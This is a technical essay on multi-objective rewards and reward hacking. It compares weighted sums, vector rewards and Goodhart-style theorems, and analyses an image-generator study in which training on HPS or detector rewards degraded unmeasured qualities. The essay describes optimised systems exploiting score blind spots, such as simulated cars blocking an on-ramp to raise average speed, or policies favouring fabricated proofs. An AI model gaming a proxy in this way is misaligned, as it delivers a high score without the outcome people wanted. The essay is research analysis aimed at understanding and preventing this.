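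On the flat sides of the front, a weighted sum cannot single out a particular mixture. At equal weights, the grey picture, the hatless picture and every mixture of the two all score 0.5. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best policy is to produce the grey picture every time. The KL penalty, which holds the policy near the original generator, removes the tie and makes the switch gradual. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that with such a penalty each weighting has a unique best policy, and that every point on the front (with the penalty counted as part of each objective) is the best for some weighting.

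In the picture example, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives each picture a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(weighted sum / β). With β = 0.1 and a generator that originally produced the three pictures equally often, the results are:

| Weight on fidelity | Average fidelity | Average lighting | Share of balanced pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 16% |
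| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2% |

Moving one quality's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the outcome almost entirely, while moving it from 0.7 to 0.8 changes it very little. Jiang and colleagues describe this unevenness for weighted sums in general, and their method chooses weights whose results are evenly spaced along the Pareto front.

The last column shows a more serious problem. Balanced pictures started at 33% and became rarer under every weighting, even the one with perfectly balanced averages. A user who asks for one picture will usually get one with either no hat or no light. The weighted-sum limit applies again when every output has to be balanced. If the reward instead takes the minimum for each picture and then averages, with the same penalty, the share of balanced pictures rises to 96%.

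Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained a simulated submarine on a standard benchmark where it collects treasure and loses a point for every step, so richer, more distant treasures take longer to reach. The environment has ten Pareto-optimal solutions on an inward-bending front. Weighted sums with 11 weightings found only two of them, the nearest treasure and the farthest. The Chebyshev rule, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result, found three. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of trade-offs instead of combining the objectives into one score, found nine.

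But the two extreme solutions are more useful than their number suggests. After discounting, one gives a treasure value of 1 with a time penalty of 1, and the other gives 18.61 with a penalty of 8.64. Alternating between them averages 9.81 with a penalty of 4.82, which is better on both measures than one of the solutions the weighted sum missed (6.78 with a penalty of 7.46). An owner who sends the submarine out every day needs only these two solutions, but someone with a single trip and a deadline needs the others.

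### Goals that no scalar reward can express

The minimum score for each picture can serve as a scalar reward, but no scalar reward can reproduce the minimum of the average scores. That minimum is 0.5 for the 50/50 mixture and 0 for each pure policy. A policy's expected reward is the average over the pictures it produces, so under any scalar reward the mixture's expected reward is exactly halfway between those of the two pure policies and can't be higher than both.

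*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general limit on combining several rewards into one. The rewards it considers are scalar and Markovian, meaning that each step's reward is a single number that depends only on the current state and action. If a rule ranks all policies using only their expected totals on several such rewards, and one scalar Markovian reward reproduces that ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected total is linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. A linear function that depends on the policy only through other linear functions must be a weighted sum of them.

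Skalse and Abate go through four rules that fail this test except in degenerate cases:

- maximise the worst of the expected totals
- maximise one total and use the next only to break ties
- count how many totals reach their thresholds
- get one total up to a threshold, then maximise another

The score 11 × fidelity + lighting follows the tie-breaking rule for single pictures with whole-number marks, but it can fail for averages. Suppose one policy averages 5.1 for fidelity and 0 for lighting, while another averages 5.0 and 10. The first policy ranks higher under the rule because its average fidelity is higher, but the second gets the higher score, 65 compared with 56.1.

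Under the theorem, a reward expresses a goal only if it orders every pair of policies correctly. If it only had to make one chosen policy optimal, the problem would be trivial, because, as Skalse and Abate note, some reward does this for any stationary deterministic policy. They argue for the stricter standard because training rarely finds the optimum, so the reward also needs to rank the mediocre policies that training produces. That seems right for reward models, which are mostly used to compare imperfect outputs.

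Skalse and Abate's second theorem limits reward models that score written answers less than it limits scalar rewards in general. It implies that no Markovian reward can express the usual kinds of risk aversion, because changing the step-by-step rewards can't, in general, apply a nonlinear function to an episode's total reward. Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each history leads to its own end state, but they set it aside because using it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. Writing an answer word by word is a tree of this kind, and a reward model scores the finished answer, so it can apply any function to the whole. The goals it still can't express concern the policy's overall behaviour, such as doing equally well on average for two groups of users.

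A developer can still train for those goals. If the goal is a smooth function U of the average scores J₁ … J_K, then

gradient of U = Σ (∂U/∂Jᵢ) × gradient of Jᵢ

At any moment this is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the current averages. If U is a smoothed minimum, most of the weight goes to the dimension with the lowest average, and it shifts when another dimension becomes the lowest.

### Are fixed weights what holds training back?

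*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models need such moving weights. It claims that fixed weights provably miss the inward-bending parts of the front, and that the randomness of a language model's output makes the problem worse. This seems to contradict the convexity results, in which randomness removes the problem. The two can be partly reconciled, because the convexity results assume that training finds the best policy in a class that includes all mixtures, and a network of limited size, trained for a limited time, may not find it. But that would be a difficulty in optimisation, which the proof about inward-bending fronts doesn't establish.

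Their experiments are inconclusive. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. One method raises the reward after the model reaches a new best trade-off. In the GRPO runs that emphasised accuracy, average accuracy rose with this method from 83.2% to 85.0%, and answers shortened from 701 tokens to 619. With balanced weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. However, the method multiplies the whole reward by a common factor without changing the relative weights. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any such factor, so these differences can't come from the method unless the implementation skips that division.

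Lu and colleagues' other method shifts weight towards the objectives whose gradients contribute most to overall improvement, and its results dominated the fixed-weight baselines. They also found that some objectives are learned much sooner than others and then plateau. Moving weight away from an objective that has plateaued would help whether or not the Pareto front is convex.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the point at which training adds the objectives together. If an action has an advantage of +2 for speed and −2 for energy use, the equal-weight sum is 0, the same as for an action that affects neither. In the paper's simulated robots, summing this early cancelled 60–65% of the total size of the advantages. The proposed method computes a separate training loss for each objective, limits the size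 of each update, and only then applies the weights. It also adds a term that pushes the policy to behave differently under different weights. On a two-objective task with a four-legged robot, the resulting set of solutions had a hypervolume (the volume of results that the solutions match or beat) of about 288,000, against 117,000 for the best of five competing methods.

All of this is still linear weighting, so weighted sums can do far better than earlier results suggested. The cancellation figure overstates the damage, because when two equally weighted objectives pull equally hard in opposite directions, making no change is correct. On a humanoid robot, training collapsed to a single trade-off when the researchers went back to early summing, and also when they kept late weighting but removed the term for varied behaviour, so early summing wasn't the only cause.

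Replacing the sum with a theoretically better formula can even make results worse. Shah and Jeewa also tested a three-objective task in which an agent collects coloured shapes in four rooms. The Chebyshev rule can in principle reach compromises that a weighted sum can't, but it found 9 solutions where the weighted sum found 12, and its hypervolume was 49, compared with 71 for the weighted sum.

### Changing the weights later

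Suppose three pictures have fidelity and lighting scores of (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9). With equal weights, each scores 0.6. A user who cares twice as much about fidelity would score them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, but nobody can work that out from three scores of 0.6. Using the minimum instead also hides differences, since the first and third pictures both get 0.3. To apply the user's weights, a developer who saved only the final scores has to score every picture again, and one whose reward model learned its weights from overall votes may need new votes.

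Vamplew and colleagues consider fast adaptation a major advantage of vector rewards, which keep one number per objective. An agent can act on the current weights for those objectives while learning how its actions affect each one, so it can adapt almost at once when the weights change.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when simulated teachers disagree. In one task, one teacher wanted a running robot to go fast and the other wanted it to go slowly and save energy. The researchers trained one agent on a reward model fitted to both teachers' pooled votes, and another on the average of two reward models, one fitted to each teacher's votes. Neither agent made progress. LEMUR's method kept the two reward models separate and trained six policies with different weights on them. It came close to the performance of an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards.

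The comparison favours LEMUR because it was scored on whichever of its six policies best suited each teacher, while the pooled and averaged agents had one policy each. A single policy cannot run both fast and slowly. A fairer baseline also had six policies, and it pooled the votes but kept a vector of reward components. LEMUR's hypervolume was about 60% higher than this baseline's on one of the four tasks and within one standard deviation of it on the other three. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping several trade-offs available rather than from having a separate reward model for each teacher.

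### "Reward is enough" and the reply

The best-known debate about scalar rewards is about intelligence in general. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all the abilities associated with intelligence could arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. Its best argument is that a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger needs to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead thieves. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, received a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It learned to balance territory against influence, and attack against defence, without a separate reward for any of them. A single goal also determines how to combine these abilities, which was very difficult to do in earlier Go programs.

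Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that rewards can represent all goals. But they say a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and they treat multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions don't usually generalise.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar rewards are instead a special case of vector rewards. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors also handles scalars, but a method that handles scalars doesn't necessarily handle vectors. They add that animals seem to have several drives whose relative importance changes, since food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one.

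A strong argument for keeping objectives separate is that it makes oversight easier. People who specify rewards will get some of them wrong, and priorities change. If a system keeps its objectives separate, a reviewer can see which trade-off it made, check what other weights would have led to, and adjust them. The system may also detect when a trade-off is unfamiliar. Suppose a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could stop and ask a human, whereas one that only maximises a total can report little more than that its action had the highest expected reward.

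The two papers are partly about different things. In Go, winning is the goal, and territory and influence matter only as ways to win, so the reward can leave them out without losing anything. Someone who asks for a picture of a hat behind a snowball wants the hat, the position and decent light for their own sake, and the reward model's score is only an estimate of how much they will like the result. AlphaZero's success is therefore weak evidence about whether one score can represent qualities of that kind. The case for vectors is also incomplete, because an agent with a vector of rewards still needs a rule for combining them. Vamplew and colleagues accept this and want the rule to be explicit and open to revision. Their approach requires measuring each objective separately, and any of those measurements can also be a poor proxy.

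## Why optimisation exploits what the score leaves out

Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs of ordinary outputs, counting every pair equally. Optimisation, however, selects for the outputs that score highest. Errors among those few outputs barely lower the measured accuracy, but they largely determine what the optimised system produces.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and gave each a proxy score equal to its true reward, except among the top-scoring answers, which the proxy ranked backwards. In best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, the true reward first rose with n and then fell. Even when the proxy ranked only the top 5% backwards, always taking the highest-scoring answer was a mistake from about n = 50. A softer rule, which sometimes picks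 a lower-scoring answer, then earned about 10% more true reward.

The reward model also scores a different mix of outputs during training. Attractiveness is a useful proxy for fidelity to the prompt only when the two are correlated, as they may be in votes that compare several generators. Training compares one generator's pictures for one prompt, and among those a more attractive picture may be no more faithful, or less so. A reward model that relies on attractiveness is then a poor guide for training.

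### How optimisation shifts the outputs

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy p that maximises

E_p[ r(a) ] − β D_KL( p ‖ p₀ )

where p₀ is the base policy, r(a) is the score of output a, and a larger β holds the policy closer to the base. The solution has a simple form. Define

p\*(a) = p₀(a) exp( r(a)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(a) and substituting it into the objective gives β log Z − β D_KL( p ‖ p\* ). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best policy. Training multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of its score and then rescales.

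Now suppose that the base policy's outputs for a prompt vary in several qualities q, which follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and that the score is a weighted sum w·q. Multiplying that bell curve by exp(w·q/β) and completing the square gives a bell curve of the same shape in a new place:

shift in the average qualities = Σw / β

If fidelity and attractiveness each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, average fidelity changes by (w_fidelity + ρ w_attractiveness) / β. A quality's own weight raises its average, and its correlation with the other quality can raise or lower it.

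In an invented example, the score gives fidelity a weight of 0.2 and attractiveness a weight of 0.8, and the two qualities have a correlation of −0.5.

| Quantity | Change, in units of 1/β |
|---|---|
| Score | +0.52 |
| Attractiveness | +0.70 |
| Fidelity | −0.20 |
| Value to users who weigh the two equally | +0.25 |
| Value to users who put 0.8 on fidelity and 0.2 on attractiveness | −0.02 |

Fidelity falls even though the score rewards it, because its own weight adds 0.2 and the correlation subtracts 0.4. Fidelity would rise if the correlation were above −0.25. Users who weigh the qualities equally would accept this as an ordinary trade-off, while users who care mostly about fidelity get slightly worse pictures. Whether this counts as hacking therefore depends on what users want, since the score, the policy and the training run are the same in both cases.

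In this linear model, if training on the score helps users at first, further training keeps helping them. The benefit can rise and then fall only if some part of the model is nonlinear. Suppose users weigh fidelity and attractiveness equally but come to dislike excessive polish, so that a picture is worth 0.5 × fidelity + 0.5 × attractiveness − 0.1 × attractiveness², with both qualities averaging zero at the start.

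| 1/β | Score | Attractiveness | Fidelity | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.52 | +0.70 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 2.5 | +1.30 | +1.75 | −0.50 | +0.32 |
| 5 | +2.60 | +3.50 | −1.00 | +0.03 |
| 8 | +4.16 | +5.60 | −1.60 | −1.14 |

As 1/β increases, the score still climbs at a constant rate, but the users' gain peaks near 1/β = 2.5 and becomes a loss shortly after 5. In general, the average true reward changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the score among the policy's current outputs. The true reward peaks where that covariance reaches zero, and the score gives no sign of this point.

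Khalaf and colleagues derive the same condition for a softened version of best-of-n and describe four possible patterns in true reward: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and an immediate decline. Their theorem allows at most one change of direction, but more are possible. For example, if an output at percentile u of the proxy score has true reward u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, the average true reward from best-of-n rises until n = 4, falls until about n = 26 and then rises again. A developer who stops at the first peak may therefore miss a better setting.

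### How far best-of-n moves

Best-of-n has no β, and n sets the strength of optimisation instead. If no two outputs share a score, the winner's percentile u has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and comparing that with a uniform draw gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers used this formula as an exact result until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound:

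D_KL( best-of-n ‖ base ) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The bound is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to repeat, but it can be far too high when they do. A generator with two equally likely outputs can never move further than log 2, or 0.69, while the bound keeps growing with n, from 0.64 at n = 4 to 3.17 at n = 64 and 5.91 at n = 1,000.

These numbers grow slowly, but a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through an exact example with five possible outputs. The base policy earns an average true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. Best-of-n under that proxy raises the true reward to 0.68 at n = 8, is still slightly ahead of the base policy at n = 64, and eventually falls to 0.10. Another proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless. With that proxy, choosing the higher-scoring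 of just two samples lowers the true reward to 0.18.

### Attributes missing from the score

Giving a quality no weight is the extreme case of a wrong weight. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising such a partial score must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, the score depends on only some of them, and resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually requires less of another. Their first theorem is that if optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise a scored one, so the score would not yet be at its maximum.

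"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation feed with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best feed has 5 of each and is worth 20. Suppose the score counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero. Optimisation then ends with 7.07 of each scored attribute and none of the others, for a value of 14.1. A feed that starts with 1 of each scored attribute and 7 of each of the others is worth 16. Its value may rise to 20 during optimisation, but it still ends lower than it started.

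A second theorem shows that the loss can be made arbitrarily large under two conditions. Some attribute outside the score must be able to fall far enough, and there must be no direction in which the world could keep changing forever while staying both possible and good. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to meet the second condition. Pictures fit the first theorem better than the second, because once a hat is missing, the picture can't get any worse in that respect. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also raised concerns about how the results apply to real settings.

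The resource assumption matters most. A generator far from its limits may be able to improve layout and lighting together, in which case a score for lighting alone need not harm layout. In the normal-distribution example, the negative correlation takes the place of the resource limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a partial score is safe for small steps if it contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. Developers would have to keep changing the score as those priorities shift, which is a reason to collect new judgments during training.

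Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a related model from the economics of employment contracts, in which workers neglect the tasks that nobody measures. An AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among dimensions. A share s of its behaviour follows the reward, and the rest follows what the developer actually wants. The paper's distortion index for each dimension is

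D = s × (reward weight / true weight) + (1 − s)

Suppose s = 0.5, fidelity and attractiveness each have a true weight of 0.5, and their reward weights are 0.2 and 0.8, as before. The index is then 0.7 for fidelity and 1.3 for attractiveness. If quality grows with the square root of effort, fidelity gets 22% of the effort instead of the half it would get under the true weights. Unmeasured dimensions have an index of 1 − s, the lowest possible.

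The index is useful because it predicts, before training starts, which dimensions will suffer, but Wang and Huang overstate what follows from it. An index above 1 doesn't guarantee extra effort, since a dimension with a much higher index can take up the budget. They also treat a single score as covering only one dimension of quality, but a weighted sum with exactly the right weights is also a single score, and it would cause no distortion. They propose experiments to test the model but report none.

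### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

In Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example, a proxy that ignores only the kitchen is safe, or "unhackable" in their term, only if the robot always cleans the same rooms. If the robot can act at random, switching from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic half the time raises the proxy score from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.5.

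Their main theorem generalises this. If the available policies include all random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The same holds for policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness. This is again because expected rewards are linear. Two linear functions that aren't equivalent differ on whether a change in some direction is an improvement, and a policy with random behaviour can be changed slightly in any direction.

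For any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. Best-of-n with n up to 64 gives such a set of 64 policies, one for each value of n. But a learned reward model isn't guaranteed to be one of the unhackable proxies, and Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" also notes that its theorem reveals little about practice. Its definition of hackability gives a good policy with a low score the same weight as a bad policy with a high score, although optimisation is unlikely to find the former. The paper describes hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out any guarantee that an imperfect score is safe to optimise, but it doesn't predict how much harm a given amount of training will do.

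### What correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues try to bound the harm. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation c among the base policy's outputs. Measuring both gains in standard deviations among those outputs, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/c) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) χ² ) ]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (p/p₀)² over the base policy's outputs, minus 1. It penalises outputs that were rare under the base policy far more heavily than KL does. The bound applies only if the base policy could produce every output that the new policy can.

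In the first normal-distribution example, the score correlates at 0.69 with value to users who weight the qualities equally. For users who put a weight of 0.8 on fidelity, the correlation is −0.04. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the score was never a proxy for what these users want, so their loss doesn't count as reward hacking.

For the first group, the bound shows how much selection is safe. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds other divergences for best-of-n, and one of those bounds implies that χ² is at most (n − 1)² / (2n − 1). With normally distributed scores, users are then certain to gain for any n up to 11. At n = 64, the bound allows a loss of 2.4 standard deviations. The actual result in the example is a gain of 1.6, because the relation between the score and the users' value stays the same for extreme pictures,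 while the bound covers every relation with the same correlation.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticise this guarantee as weak and derive the worst possible true reward directly. Their bound is

true gain ≥ c × proxy gain − √(1 − c²) × √( χ² − proxy gain² )

At n = 64 it reduces the possible loss from 2.4 standard deviations to 2.0. But both bounds reach zero at the same point, so the new one doesn't extend the range in which improvement is certain. Extending that range requires knowing more about the true reward than its correlation with the proxy. The paper's other method adds the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It then shows which features the worst-case reward depends on, so developers can see where a policy is vulnerable.

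Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. The true reward was a short total commute, and the proxy was average speed, which is correlated with short commutes when people drive normally. Optimising average speed without a penalty led the cars to block a motorway on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. With a chi-squared penalty on how far traffic states and actions departed from the original ones, the true reward instead rose to −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true reward itself. In the paper's language-model test, optimising without a penalty also did serious damage, and the chi-squared penalty worked slightly better than a KL penalty.

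### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), offers a general explanation called the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It attributes reward hacking to three forces:

- Compression: the evaluator reduces a rich set of features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to a simple score, so very different outputs can score the same.
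- Amplification: optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs where the score is high and the real quality is low.
- Co-adaptation: the policy and the evaluator adjust to each other over repeated rounds and can settle on shared blind spots.

Compressing quality into one score doesn't by itself imply reward hacking. Wahi notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks every output correctly, even though its values are all wrong, so best-of-n with it can't make outputs systematically worse. Hacking can also occur when the score leaves out no dimension. In the normal-distribution example, the score includes both qualities, and the damage comes from their weights and correlation.

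Tied scores are also less dangerous than the hypothesis suggests. The survey's example is a valid proof and a fabricated one that receive the same score. Under the KL-regularised optimum, two outputs with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the base policy. Suppose 1% of the base policy's answers are valid proofs, 9% are fabrications, and the rest are obvious failures that score lower. Heavy optimisation raises valid proofs to 10% and fabrications to 90%, preserving the nine-to-one ratio. Users are better off than before if a fabrication is merely worthless, but they may be much worse off if it misleads them.

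According to the survey, policies drift into the reward model's blind spots because high scores take less effort to get there. The formula has no term for effort, so the argument must rest on another assumption, such as that fabrications are more common to begin with or easier to learn. That seems plausible for a network with limited training, but it is a claim about how training searches for high scores, and it doesn't follow from the fact that the reward model compresses quality into one score.

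Hacking doesn't require co-adaptation either. Best-of-n sampling with a fixed reward model changes neither the generator nor the evaluator, but it can still select worse outputs as n grows. Wahi distinguishes this from training a policy against a fixed evaluator, and from cases where developers repair the evaluator and the policy then adapts to the repair. The survey's third force strictly applies only to the last case.

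### Noise and distribution shift as rival explanations

Noise in a reward model doesn't necessarily stop optimisation from improving true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as true quality plus an error. If quality has no upper limit, and the error is independent of quality and light-tailed (extreme errors become rare at least exponentially fast), then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. In the normal-distribution example, adding independent noise to the score doesn't change how far the qualities shift for a given β, though each gain requires more KL divergence.

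Heavy-tailed errors are much worse. Huge errors are then common enough that a policy can reach an enormous average score by producing outputs with such errors a tiny fraction of the time, with almost no KL penalty and no improvement in quality. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models for text, but the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would score unusually highly. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 and the KL divergence by 13.

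Random mistakes in the votes also do limited damage if there are enough votes. When a quarter of labels are flipped at random, a 90% preference looks like 70% and a 60% preference looks like 55%, but the majority still prefers the same answer. However, Khalaf and colleagues found hacking with reward models trained on such labels, but the models were very small, so noise may not have been the only cause.

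Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors are probably not independent of quality. Wrong weights produce this dependence. For the users who give fidelity a weight of 0.8, the error is 0.6 × attractiveness − 0.6 × fidelity. Its covariance with what they value is −0.54, which slightly more than cancels the gain of 0.52 that a correct score would have given them.

Distribution shift is the other common explanation. A reward model sees certain kinds of output during its own training, the policy moves on to unfamiliar ones, and the score becomes unreliable there. This fits the on-ramp case, since human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely. It doesn't fit Wahi's second proxy, whose worst error is on the most common output. The Proxy Compression Hypothesis counts distribution shift as part of amplification, which makes the hypothesis broad and hard to refute. To get a distinct prediction,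 one has to isolate the claim about lost or underweighted dimensions:

| Explanation | Which qualities fall | When the harm begins | Effect of more votes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, light-tailed noise | None in particular | Gains become more costly but don't reverse | Helps |
| Distribution shift | Those the score misjudges in unfamiliar outputs | After the policy has moved away from the base | Little, unless the votes cover the new outputs |
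| Lost or underweighted dimensions | Those with little weight that conflict with heavily weighted ones | Possibly from the first update | Little, because the weights stay the same |

Under the explanation in the last row, one can predict which quality will fall, even under a strong KL penalty, from the weights and the correlations among the base policy's outputs. Noise and distribution shift don't allow this prediction. In practice the explanations overlap, since a reward model trained on few votes can also get its weights wrong by chance. One way to tell them apart is to train several reward models on different samples of votes, because chance errors would differ between models, while an underweighted dimension would be underweighted in all of them.

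## Reward hacking in image generation

If hacking comes from dimensions that a reward leaves out or underweights, then rewards that measure different things should damage different qualities. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same image generator on several rewards. The results mostly fit this prediction, but one kind of fault appeared under every reward.

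### One generator, four rewards

The generator was Janus-Pro-1B, a small open model that produces a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Training ran for about 3,000 steps with one of four rewards:

- HPSv2 (HPS for short), which predicts people's overall choices
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things the prompt names
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
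- HPS and the detector together

The researchers tracked eight automatic scores. HPS, PickScore, Aesthetic Score and DeQA (an image-quality rating) mostly reflect how an image looks or whether people prefer it. The detector, ORM and VQAScore reflect how well it matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward covers both.

| Trained on | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
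| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Detector, ORM | Vivid, over-saturated |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and detector | HPS and detector, more moderately | No clear pattern | Still over-saturated |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. Like HPS, PickScore is based on people's overall choices, so it should have risen too if HPS training had made pictures that people generally like better.

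Hong and colleagues chart only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. They don't explain the collapse. If the HPS score itself fell, the cause was probably unstable training, since reward hacking keeps the score being optimized high.

The detector and ORM runs also made the pictures less varied. The survey by Wang and colleagues, which proposed the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, lists loss of diversity as a common result of reward hacking in image and video generators. Diversity is a property of a set of pictures, so a score for one picture can't include it, however many dimensions the score covers.

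### The faults that every reward missed

Under all four rewards, the generator produced artifacts such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head blended into it. To test whether reward models can detect artifacts, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, and human judges had marked one as clean and the other as containing artifacts. A reward model received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

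| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Artifact picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS did about as well as random guessing at picking the clean picture. Aesthetic Score did worse, and random guessing would do that badly only about 1% of the time, so training on it may favour damaged pictures. The detector and ORM mostly gave both pictures in a pair the same score. The detector's scores differed in 59 pairs, and the clean picture scored higher in 46 of them. For one prompt, a bird above a pair of scissors, the detector gave both pictures 1.0, ORM gave both 0.0, and HPS scored the damaged one slightly higher.

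This shows that a blind spot exists, but not that training exploited it. Hong and colleagues found that none of the four rewards reduced artifacts during training, but a small generator makes plenty of artifacts even before that training. The 1B model's score on EvalAlign, a benchmark of how faithful pictures are to reality, barely changed, from 0.764 before training to 0.757 after training with HPS and 0.783 after training with the detector. Training with these rewards seems mainly to have left this model's artifacts in place.

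ArtifactReward, the paper's remedy, is a prompt for an existing model. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is

R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities the model gives to each answer. The researchers left the model's weights alone and optimised the wording of the question. They started with one plain sentence. In each round, a language model looked at examples that the current wording got wrong, suggested reasons and wrote new versions, and the researchers kept the versions whose answers best fitted the human labels. One resulting prompt asks about irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and says to ignore deliberate artistic styles. All this took about 200 labelled pictures. Hong and colleagues describe no separate test set, so the 0.80 may partly reflect pictures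 that also shaped the prompt.

Developers have started to measure such faults directly. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained with four separate rewards, one for visual naturalness, and a dedicated model for detecting malformed written characters.

### Worse on some dimensions, better overall

On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world, GPT-4o scores each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The total gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Hong and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the larger Janus-Pro-7B:

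| Trained on | 1B | 1B, with ArtifactReward added | 7B | 7B, with ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

Every trained 1B model beat the untrained one on WISE, including the HPS model, despite its lower detector and ORM scores. The same run therefore showed both hacking, in the paper's broad sense, and net improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires the true reward to end below its starting level, so the 1B runs wouldn't count as hacking under it if WISE were taken as the true reward.

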